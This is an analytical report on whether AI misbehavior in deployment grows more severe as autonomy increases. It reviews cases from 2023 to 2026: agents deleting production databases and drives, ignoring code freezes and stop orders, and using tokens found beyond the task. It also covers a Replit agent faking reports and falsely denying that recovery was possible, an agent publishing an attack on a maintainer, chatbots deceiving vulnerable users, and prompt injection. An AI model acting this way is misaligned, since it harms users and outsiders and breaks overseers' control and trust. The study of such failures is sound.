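# Is AI misbehavior in deployment becoming more severe as systems gain autonomy?

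## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him and insisted that he did not love his wife. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live business database during a freeze on all changes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented failures, opens with these cases. Both are examples of deployed misbehavior, meaning conduct by an AI system in real use that its user or operator did not ask for or had forbidden.

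Two cases cannot establish a trend, though these suggest one from alarming words to damaging acts, with growing autonomy as the reason. They also differ in more than their dates. The Bing chatbot could produce only text, and the journalist could close the window. The Replit agent could run commands on a live system, and the founder learned of the deletion once it was complete. Any answer about severity and its causes has to consider these differences separately.

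### Agents and autonomy

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages, in pursuit of a goal someone has set, though there is no agreed definition. *Agentic AI* (2026), an overview from the French data protection authority CNIL, cites a February 2026 OECD report that lists around ten definitions. Wang and colleagues find that most of them describe a system that acts in an environment on someone's behalf over several steps, and they treat the system's independence as a matter of degree.

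Autonomy is how much a system does between one point of human involvement and the next. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade it by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that the level of autonomy is a design choice, they compare agents that have the same model, tools and computer and receive the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, the user plans the research and the agent offers search terms and summaries. If the user is a consultant instead, the agent plans and does the work and comes back for feedback, and the user may have no way to take over directly.

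Suppose a company asks a coding agent to delete old test records, and the model selects the customer table by mistake. At first, a person must approve every command. They notice the error and refuse, so the failure is a bad suggestion that wastes a minute. Later, the company stops requiring approval. The same model makes the same mistake, and the customer records are deleted before anyone looks. A test of the model alone would give it the same score in both cases.

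Autonomy is therefore a property of a deployment, and whether newer models are more autonomous depends partly on how people choose to run them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that the longest sessions of its coding agent Claude Code lengthened smoothly across model releases, which suggests that existing models could already work with more autonomy than they exercised. Capability still matters to that choice. In the governance framework *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an agent's capability informs but does not determine how much autonomy an organization allows it.

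Requiring approval may not limit an agent's autonomy in practice. Wang and colleagues note that an agent can skip a checkpoint, and that a person who approves everything provides no real oversight. In either case, the company's two deployments work the same way. An agent's tools also need to be considered separately from its autonomy. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs calculations all day without supervision, but can do nothing else, has high autonomy and low agency.

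The step from Bing to Replit mixes changes in access and supervision. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to "how much the system was allowed to do on its own", which covers both. If harm has grown because agents gained write access to databases, narrower permissions would help even with nobody watching, but if it has grown because people stopped checking, they would have to start checking again.

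Published scales of autonomy also differ. Level 1 is the least autonomous level on Feng and colleagues' scale, but in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, which use a three-level scale from the research center CSET, it means that a system operates with no simultaneous human oversight. Wang and colleagues use two bands, and the high band includes both systems whose user approves a plan in advance and systems whose user only sees a summary afterwards.

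### Harm, severity and exposure

Realized harm is a consequence that a real party suffered, not one that somebody has only shown to be possible. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of 487 publicly disclosed events, includes an example of each from the summer of 2025. The Replit deletion counts as realized because a company lost data. In the other case, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on the malicious content. Kumar and colleagues code that case as demonstrated only, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

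An incident is one recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, limits the word to actual harm and classes near misses as hazards. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, contains incidents that fall outside CSET's definition of AI harm. Two counts of "incidents" may therefore cover different kinds of events.

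Severity is how bad the consequences of one failure are, a separate matter from how often failures happen. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, build the separation into their measurements of 15 models. They first take the share of tasks in which an agent violates a constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations. Then, looking only at the tasks with violations, they grade the worst violation in each as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0) and take the average. The product is the risk:

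risk = P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, always trivially, has a risk of 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, the same as an agent that breaks a rule in 2.5% of tasks, always gravely (0.025 × 1.0). The owner of a production database would not consider the two equivalent. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason: an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Their scale also stops at "high", so a lost database and a far larger disaster could receive the same grade, and a trend measured on it would not show any increase in severity beyond that level.

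Severity depends largely on reversibility, which is whether anyone can undo the effect of an action and how difficult or expensive that would be. Wang and colleagues point out that an action can be undone only if it leaves the means of recovery intact. For example, a file in the recycle bin is easy to restore, but one deleted by a command that bypasses the bin may be lost for good. Perset and Aranda's definition of a serious incident includes a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is both serious and irreversible.

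An out-of-scope effect is a change in the world that the operator had not allowed the agent to make. It need not be severe. In one case that Wang and colleagues collected, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and the agent bought a dozen for about $31. They observe that if the agent had been configured only to report, the same request would have returned a list.

Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, measured in runs, actions or hours. It is the denominator of any failure rate. For example, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, where flight hours are the exposure. Public records of agent failures mostly lack exposure figures. Kumar and colleagues state that their registry is not a census of deployed systems or agent runs and cannot supply failure rates. *A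 Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) identifies a similar gap in published incident reports, which do not give the number of out-of-scope attempts that came before a successful one or the number that safeguards blocked.

### Five claims that can come apart

"AI misbehavior is becoming more severe as systems gain autonomy, and people have got used to it" contains at least five claims.

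1. The worst failures are getting worse. A rise in the gravest realized harm each year, beyond what growth in use would produce by itself, would count for this; a flat maximum in spite of growing use would count against it.
2. The average failure is getting worse. This needs a representative sample of failures graded on one scale, with the mean going up; a steady or falling mean would contradict it.
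3. Harm per unit of use is rising. Total harm would have to grow faster than exposure, and the claim fails if exposure grew faster.
4. Greater autonomy causes the rise. The best support would be worse outcomes when the same model does the same task with fewer human checks, and the claim would lose most of its force if the difference vanished once models, tools and permissions matched.
5. People tolerate the worse failures. Weaker corrections after a grave failure than people once made after a milder one would be evidence for this, while tighter limits after each grave failure would be evidence against it.

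The worst failure on record can become more severe while the agents stay exactly as dangerous as before, so one claim about severity can be true when another is false. Suppose one failure in a thousand destroys something nobody can restore, and this proportion never changes. In a year with 100 failures, the chance of at least one such loss is about 10%. In a year with 10,000 failures, at least one is close to certain, and the expected number is ten.

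Or suppose that agents improve, failing in one task per thousand instead of one per hundred, but the average failure becomes five times as bad because people now trust them with more important work. Harm per task has halved, so users are better off. But someone reading incident reports would have good reason to think users are worse off, because the average incident is more severe.

The available records make it likely that a change in reporting will be mistaken for a change in AI behavior. Wang and colleagues warn that public documentation may over-represent severe outcomes, and that failures caught inside an organization rarely appear. If journalists ignore small failures, the average reported failure will be more severe than the average failure overall, and reported severity could change with journalists' interests even if the systems behave the same.

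It is also hard to tell whether autonomy itself makes misbehavior more severe. High-autonomy incidents in the corpus of Wang and colleagues fall largely in its later years, so any comparison by autonomy is partly a comparison of older systems with newer ones. Kumar and colleagues decline to infer an effect of autonomy from their registry, in part because cases came to light in very different ways at different autonomy levels. Some harms also need no autonomy, since the same literature includes deaths that followed conversations with chatbots.

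Tolerance, in the worrying sense, means that a company has lowered its standard for acceptable agent behavior. Keeping an agent after a bad failure does not prove this, because the agent may have become more valuable or the company may have fixed the cause.

### Normalization of deviance

A moving standard is usually called normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because no disaster has followed. Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers repeatedly found erosion on them after flights. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes why the warnings were easy to accept. Some were mixed, with a damaged flight followed by one with little or no damage, which convinced engineers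 that they had fixed the problem. Some were weak because they arose in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected a repeat. Others became routine, until the erosion looked like a sign that the machine was working as predicted. Every safe return reinforced the belief that it was safe to fly, and each finding of acceptable risk went up the hierarchy and became the basis for the next. Schedules left no time to study an ambiguous problem thoroughly, and senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for their information. Challenger lifted off at 36°F, although engineers at the boosters' manufacturer had advised against launching below 53°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan had expected to find calculating managers who broke the rules, but she found that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision process.

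In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the term to AI in an essay whose core the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that language models do not follow instructions consistently, yet vendors build systems that let model output trigger consequential actions. When this goes well, as it usually does, organizations lower their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". The danger is greatest when there is an attacker. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model may act on them. Organizations that have not yet suffered a successful attack believe they are secure when they have only been lucky.

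This argument is about unwarranted trust, and it includes no measured trend in severity. It could be right even if the average failure were getting milder. Willison came to the essay with the opposite worry, that prompt injection had not yet caused a headline case of real economic harm and that nobody would care until it did. Rehberger's own research is consistent with that lack of harm. His blog, Embrace the Red, is the source of 75 of the 336 records of actions by generative AI agents in Kumar and colleagues' registry, more than any other source, and none of the 75 involved realized harm.

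In the Challenger analogy, an unsupervised run that skips a safeguard and ends well corresponds to an eroded O-ring on a shuttle that returned safely. A deleted production database is different because it is already a loss, at least for the company that owned it. Vaughan's mechanism depends on disaster not happening, so it better explains why people stop checking agents than why they would carry on as before after serious damage.

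In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) extend the idea from users and vendors to the leading AI developers. They argue that four conditions behind earlier disasters are present at these developers: pressure to ship, false assurance from past success, structures that keep safety information from decision-makers, and weakening independent oversight. They add that a new technology has no mature standard to depart from, so whatever the industry does becomes the baseline, and that NASA did not have this problem to the same degree.

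Barkett and colleagues concede that the evidence so far also fits a second reading, in which organizations are learning and adapting under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two, they propose looking at what prompts each policy change, since learning should follow new safety information and normalization should follow competitive events. For example, a company's decision to drop approval prompts fits learning if it follows tests showing that its agents now stop before destructive commands, but fits normalization if it comes a month after its main rival dropped them, with no new tests.

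## Reported failures of deployed systems from 2023 to 2026

Seven cases between February 2023 and April 2026 fairly represent what people mean when they say that AI failures have become more serious. For each, it helps to know what the system was allowed to do, what it did, who lost what and how much they got back, and how long anyone had to stop it. The amount recovered sometimes changed within days of the first headlines, so early and late reports of the same case can describe quite different losses.

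### Hostile replies in 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft let people on a waiting list try a new version of its search engine Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The chatbot could only look things up and write replies. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked with it for two hours and asked about its "shadow self", the part of a personality that someone represses. Fortune (2023) printed much of what followed. The replies went from cordial to mistrustful and then to declarations of love. When Roose answered that he was happily married, the chatbot wrote that he and his wife did not love each other and had just had a boring Valentine's Day. It kept returning to love even though he tried several times to change the subject. Roose had called the new Bing his favorite search engine a week earlier, but he took that back in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot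 Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) and described himself as unsettled and even frightened.

*Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, an Associated Press story carried by NBC DFW, describes the chatbot's hostile replies to an AP reporter who had asked about its past mistakes. The chatbot compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, insulted the reporter's face and teeth, and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. A false accusation of murder can do real damage, but this one appeared in a private chat, and the public learned of it only because the AP reported it.

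Microsoft attributed its chatbot's behavior to long sessions of 15 or more questions and said they could lead to a "style we didn't intend". However, the AP had received defensive replies after only a handful of questions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said it was disingenuous to describe the problem as one of tone, since the chatbot could defame people and leave users deeply disturbed. ChatGPT, a similar product, produced insults far less often, which led him to think that Microsoft had removed guardrails OpenAI had built.

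The users in these conversations suffered distress, and they could end the conversation at any moment by closing the window. Microsoft soon capped sessions at five exchanges. Its announcement, *The new Bing & Edge*, reports that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, one of the few exposure figures available for any of the seven cases. It does not report how many of those long conversations turned hostile.

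### Deleted data and an outage in 2025

In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a service for building software from ordinary-language descriptions ("vibe coding"), deleted a customer's live database after he had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent could write code, run it, and change the database from inside a development session. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows the posts of the customer, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. On July 18 he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He then found that the database was gone. It held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune reported that month. Lemkin had no chance to intervene, and in one post he wondered whether the deletion had happened since his last session.

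After the deletion, the agent wrote that Replit's rollback, a feature that returns a project to an earlier state, did not work for databases and that every version was gone. This was false, and on July 19 Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. If he had believed the agent, its messages could have done more harm than the deletion, because a short outage might have become a permanent loss. Another message put the loss at months of work, although Lemkin had counted July 17 as his seventh day of vibe coding. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, had remarked during the Bing affair that chatbots "respond with what is probable, not what is true", and the same caution applies to an agent's description of damage it has caused.

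Lemkin kept using Replit, with less enthusiasm. On July 20 he tried another code freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that users had no way to enforce one. The freeze was an instruction in a conversation and did not change the agent's permissions.

A few days after Lemkin's posts, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, a user who was trying it out. The software blogger Vanlightly groups the two cases because both agents failed to repair what they had broken. Replit's failure to repair the damage is arguably worse, since a working remedy existed and the agent's output steered Lemkin away from it.

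Google launched another coding agent, Antigravity, on November 18, 2025, for hobbyists and professional developers. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports on an early user, Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer from Greece who knew a little web programming. He asked for a program that would let him rate photographs and would then sort them into folders. He was using Turbo mode, in which the agent executes commands without asking first. The agent ran a command meant to clear the project's cache, but the command targeted the root of his D: drive and erased everything on it, bypassing the Recycle Bin.

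Tassos could not recover the files from the drive, but most of them were also saved on another drive. He accepted some of the blame but argued that Google shared it for building a tool with no guardrails against obviously dangerous commands. Google said it was investigating. Several other users reported that Antigravity had wiped parts of their projects, and an unconfirmed post on Google's developer forum, *CRITICAL BUG*, describes much the same error on a C: drive.

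Leaving approval on might have saved the D: drive, but Tassos was not a developer, and someone who cannot read a deletion command may well approve it. A check that the path lay inside the project folder would have protected him whether or not he was watching.

The details of the third case of 2025 are in dispute. In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, were using the company's coding agent, Kiro, on their own systems. The Financial Times later reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the engineers had let Kiro make changes, that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. GeekWire summarizes both the report and Amazon's rebuttal. Wang and colleagues add that Kiro was supposed to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, and bypassed the two-person sign-off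 for production changes.

Amazon blames user error. It says someone had misconfigured the tool's role, the set of permissions it ran under, and that any developer tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same disruption. It calls the interruption brief but gives no duration. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it.

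These accounts are largely compatible. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, and the agent's plan explains why it happened, if the Financial Times's sources are right. There is also little disagreement about the size of the loss. People in mainland China who had nothing to do with Kiro could not view their spending in Cost Explorer for half a day. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". The employee was including a second event. Amazon first called the report of that event entirely false, and a spokesperson then said it had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS.

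### Reputation, email and car rentals in 2026

On February 11, 2026, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model work continuously on a user's behalf. The agent had its own accounts, including one on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a website where it could publish.

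Willison (2026), in a link post titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes how the agent submitted a small speed improvement for a task that matplotlib had marked as suitable for beginners, and how Shambaugh closed the submission. The agent replied with a link to its post, which accused him of prejudice and, as 404 Media quotes it, of deciding that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors". Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. In his own account, which has the same title, Shambaugh explains that he had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken to do it himself, because he wanted newcomers to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

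Shambaugh had never used the agent and could not have stopped it. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took its side, mostly where people had followed a link to the agent's post rather than his. The news site Ars Technica then covered the affair in an article that attributed to him quotations he had never written. It withdrew the article and acknowledged that AI had fabricated the quotations.

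It is unclear whether the agent misbehaved, because a person may have told it to write the attack, which would make the case harassment with a new tool. Shambaugh considered that entirely possible but thought it made little difference, since one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands. The distinction is crucial, however, for judging whether agents act against their operators' wishes. The operator came forward anonymously later that month and apologized, claiming, according to The Decoder, neither to have commissioned the post nor to have read it before publication. The operator also described an isolated virtual machine that kept personal data from leaking, which protected only the operator. Shambaugh noted that the explanation left out why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

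Nobody can now check the operator's story, though it may well be true. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator deleted the machine, which left the agent's internal structure unrecoverable. Some suspicion is reasonable, because 404 Media reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a lot of human activity posing as AI behavior.

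Twelve days after the matplotlib post, an OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails from the main inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to TechBriefly (2026). She had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox before she connected it to her main one.

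Yue attributed the failure to compaction. When a conversation grows too long for a model to take in at once, software such as OpenClaw replaces the earlier part with a summary, and this summary left out the order to wait. If the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, no amount of testing on a small inbox would have revealed the fault. The weeks without trouble still gave the kind of false reassurance that Rehberger warned about.

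The user noticed the deletions as they happened, which nobody did in the Replit or Antigravity cases. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she orders the agent to stop by instant message and it continues. She had to run to the Mac mini, the small computer that hosted the agent, and end it there. Reports differ on how much she lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

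The last of the seven cases affected a small company, PocketOS, and its customers. PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, April 24, 2026, it was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in staging, a separate setup where developers try out changes. The company's founder describes the incident in an angry post on X (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

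The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required a token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every kind of operation. One request deleted the production database in about nine seconds. It seemed to delete the volume's backups too, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

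Crane's post, the only version many readers will have seen, describes the recent data as lost, possibly for good. Railway had recovered it by April 27. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Railway explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. The damage was therefore a weekend of emergency work for a number of small businesses, and neither side has described any permanent loss of records.

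Two details bear on the cause of the deletion. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, where the request took effect immediately and could not be undone, whereas a deletion through Railway's website could have been reversed within 48 hours. The token also gave far more access than its job needed. Crane claims that Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab replies that it did, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

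PocketOS had also written safety rules for the agent. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession. The assumption is plausible, and it fits Railway's remark that agents often get the boundary between staging and production wrong. But models readily produce accounts of their errors when users demand them, and the Replit agent's messages are a good reason not to treat such accounts as records of what happened.

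### The cases side by side

| Case | What the system could do | What it did | Who bore the loss | Time to intervene | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Search the web and write replies | Declared love to one user, accused another of murder | The users in the conversations | The whole conversation | Nothing to restore |
| Replit, July 2025 | Run code and change a live database | Deleted the database during a freeze | Lemkin's company | None | The data, by rollback |
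| Antigravity, late 2025 | Run commands on a personal computer without approval | Erased a D: drive | The user | None | Nothing from the drive, but most files had copies elsewhere |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Change AWS systems with an engineer's access | Deleted and recreated an environment, by the Financial Times account | Cost Explorer customers in mainland China | Unknown | The service, after about 13 hours |
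| MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | Submit code and publish posts from its own accounts | Published an attack on a maintainer | Shambaugh, who had never used it | None for Shambaugh | An apology |
| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | Read and delete email | Deleted emails after orders to wait and to stop | Yue | Long enough to send stop commands, which failed | Unclear |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Run commands, and use any token it found | Deleted a production database | PocketOS, car rental companies and their customers | About nine seconds | All the data, within about three days |

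### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The later failures mostly caused harm through actions rather than words. Bing's chatbot in 2023 could write hostile replies but could not delete a database. In five of the six later cases, the harm was a change to files, messages or a running service, which did not depend on anyone reading what the agent wrote.

The matplotlib case is the exception because its damage, like Bing's, came from words. Bing falsely accused an AP reporter of murder, a far worse charge than the gatekeeping alleged in the matplotlib case, but its accusation stayed in a chat window. The gatekeeping charge appeared on a public website, where it persuaded some readers and drew press coverage. The consequences differed because only the matplotlib system had permission to publish, so even for offensive text, the severity of a failure depends on where the system can send it.

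Harm also began to reach people who had never used the system. Roose and the AP reporter had opened the chat themselves, but Shambaugh, the Cost Explorer customers and the people waiting for their rental cars could not have protected themselves by using AI more carefully. Wang and colleagues also found harm to non-users among the high-autonomy incidents in their much larger collection.

The safeguards that failed were also fairly similar across cases. Lemkin, Yue and PocketOS had all told their agents in writing what not to do, but each agent was still technically able to do it. Crane rightly concludes that a rule in a prompt is only advice, and that the systems the agent can reach must enforce it.

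It is less clear how much of the blame belongs to AI. Amazon's argument that a person could have caused the same outage applies to most of these cases. Replit let a development session touch a live database, and PocketOS kept a powerful token in an ordinary file, so a careless employee or a faulty script could have destroyed the same data. But few employees would respond to a credential mismatch by searching unrelated files for a token and then deleting a storage volume. Abdelwahab adds that a person who realizes they have made a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going. Agents therefore exposed familiar weaknesses in ways the systems' builders had not planned for. Narrower permissions would have prevented the Replit and PocketOS losses even with nobody watching, which is some evidence that excessive access contributed as much to the losses as missing supervision.

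### Why the sequence cannot show rising severity

The table offers little evidence that failures got worse over time among the agent cases. The drive erased in 2025 was a greater permanent loss than the database deleted in 2026, because Railway recovered the database. The Kiro outage and the PocketOS deletion may have affected the most outsiders, but nobody has published a count for either. Severity clearly increased between 2023 and 2025, when the cases changed from a system that could only write to systems that could act, but the table has only one case from before that change.

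Severity is also harder to grade when a reported loss is later reversed. Someone grading these cases early would have recorded, on the day of the deletion, that rollback could not restore the database in the Replit case and, on the first weekend of the PocketOS case, that three months of reservations were missing. Both entries would have been wrong within days. Severity scores based on first reports will tend to overstate such losses, and if a growing share of cases becomes public through owners' first alarmed posts, average severity will appear to rise even if actual severity does not.

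These cases are famous because they make good stories. Yue lost only a few hundred emails, but her post about it drew close to 10 million views (Fortune, 2026) and became news because of her job. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that incident databases have the same bias because they draw so heavily on news reports, which favor events that are novel or emotive, tell a human story or involve measurable harm. They instead collected more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations and command-line sessions that people had posted on X. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which a system acted against its user's intentions, concealed something or showed related behavior. Many caused real harm, though none was catastrophic. The famous cases are therefore not isolated, but this collection is also biased because people choose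 what to post on X.

Lemkin, Tassos, Shambaugh, Yue and Crane all posted their own accounts online, and journalists published the Bing conversations. The Kiro outage was the only case inside a large company that had not announced it, and it became public because employees talked to a newspaper. Individuals and founders have every reason to complain in public, while a corporation whose own agent loses its data has good reasons to keep quiet. So the public cases may make the typical failure look worse than it is and still leave out some of the largest ones.

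*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists seven of the 109 entries added to the AI Incident Database between February and April 2026 as failures of agents and workflow software. The seven include the Antigravity, Kiro and PocketOS incidents, an agent that reportedly deleted the production systems and database snapshots of DataTalks.Club, and another that allegedly deleted 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. The largest group, with 22 entries, consists of scams that use faked images, voices or video. Many of the 109 entries describe events from earlier years that editors had only just found, so the date an entry was added is a poor guide to when the failure happened.

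None of the seven cases includes a count of the runs that went well. Yue had weeks of successful runs, and Lemkin had several days he was happy with. Without such counts, nobody can tell from these cases whether agents became more dangerous or people used them more.

Chatbots continued to be offensive after agents arrived. In January 2026, Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao, part of the Chinese messaging app WeChat, reportedly insulted a user who had asked for help debugging code. The incident drew far less attention than Bing's similar behavior had, perhaps because a rude chatbot was no longer news. Nine of the 109 new entries concern chatbots and companions, more than concern agents. Some of those nine involve deaths, a more serious harm than any in the table.

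## Deaths linked to chatbots that could only talk

Nobody died in any of the seven cases from Bing to PocketOS. Some of the gravest harms that people have attributed to language models are deaths linked to chatbots that could only write replies. One of these deaths happened in early 2023, within weeks of Bing's declarations of love. When that death is included, the history from rude chatbots to deleted databases no longer looks like steady escalation.

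### Three deaths between 2023 and 2025

A Belgian man in his thirties, a father of two, died by suicide after talking for six weeks with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow gave the newspaper La Libre an anonymous interview, and the paper saw the chats. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* summarizes La Libre's account. The man had become increasingly anxious about the climate, and Eliza's replies almost always followed his reasoning and seemed to push him further into his fears. When he told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, it did not try to dissuade him.

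Whether he would have lived without the chatbot conversations is a matter of judgment. His widow had worried about his mental state before the conversations became intense, but she is convinced that he would have lived without them. The psychiatrist who treated him agrees. Belga mentions no court case. The chatbot's founder said his team was working on safety, and users who express suicidal thoughts now receive a message directing them to prevention services.

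Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. It is established that he had long romantic conversations with the characters, which the court papers quote. Garcia alleges that the app addicted him, that its makers designed it to create emotional dependence, and that it caused his death.

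The fullest official account is the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). It retells Garcia's complaint, because at that stage a court has to treat a plaintiff's allegations as true. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death, and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The parties settled in January 2026, before Garcia had to prove her case, so the court did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, and the terms are undisclosed. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or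 reopen the case.

The same defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, KEYT reports, and families have since sued OpenAI over deaths linked to ChatGPT. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

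Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017 and was having bouts of confusion by early 2025. On Facebook Messenger he came across "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reconstructs what followed from the full transcript and interviews with his family. The chatbot flirted with him and proposed a meeting, and he suggested visiting her instead. He repeatedly asked whether she was real, and the chatbot assured him that she was and gave him an address in New York. On March 25, 2025, he hurried off in the dark to catch a train, fell, and died of his injuries three days later.

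The transcript, the trip and the fall are well documented. It is less certain what he would have done if the chatbot had told him it was software. His daughter thinks he probably would not have believed anyone was waiting for him. Meta declined to comment on the death, and the family does not appear to have sued.

Meta's internal rules did not prohibit its chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing meetings, so this chatbot did not break its operator's rules, unlike the Replit agent that ignored the code freeze. This report still counts the case as misbehavior because the user asked the chatbot a direct question and it answered falsely, though he had not asked it to.

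### Harm through persuasion and harm through action

A chatbot's text could harm these three people only through its effect on what they believed, felt, wanted or did. This is harm through persuasion, whether or not the system aims to persuade. Harm through action doesn't depend on influencing a person in this way. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the bookings disappeared regardless of what anyone thought of the agent's messages.

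Persuasion of this sort often builds up over weeks or months. A companion chatbot is available at any hour and tends to agree, so a frightened or lonely person meets little resistance. A person who becomes attached to the chatbot then gives its replies more weight. The Belgian man's widow compared Eliza to a drug he could not live without. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI's chatbots had human mannerisms, remembered what children told them, and were possessive in a way that distanced children from the people around them. She also cited public reporting that users spend an average of more than two hours a day with the characters. Garcia was a party to a lawsuit when she testified, and no court has tested her claims about the company's motives. But her account of the mechanism resembles the one from Belgium, which involved a different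 company's chatbot.

Harm does not require long use, however. Wongbandue's whole transcript is about a thousand words long. He was already confused, and the false belief that a woman was expecting him was enough to make him leave the house.

Kevin Roose could protect himself from Bing by closing the window. That option is much less useful to someone who is attached to the chatbot or believes what it writes. Setzer's parents confiscated his phone, and five days later he found it. Wongbandue's wife hid his phone too, his daughter pleaded with him, and his son called the police, who said they could not stop him from leaving. Both families had far longer to intervene than the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's database, but the extra time did not prevent either death.

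The chatbots had low autonomy by Wang and colleagues' definition, since the user took part in every exchange. Human involvement is a safeguard with a coding agent, but a companion chatbot's replies may harm the same person who reads them, so more involvement means more exposure.

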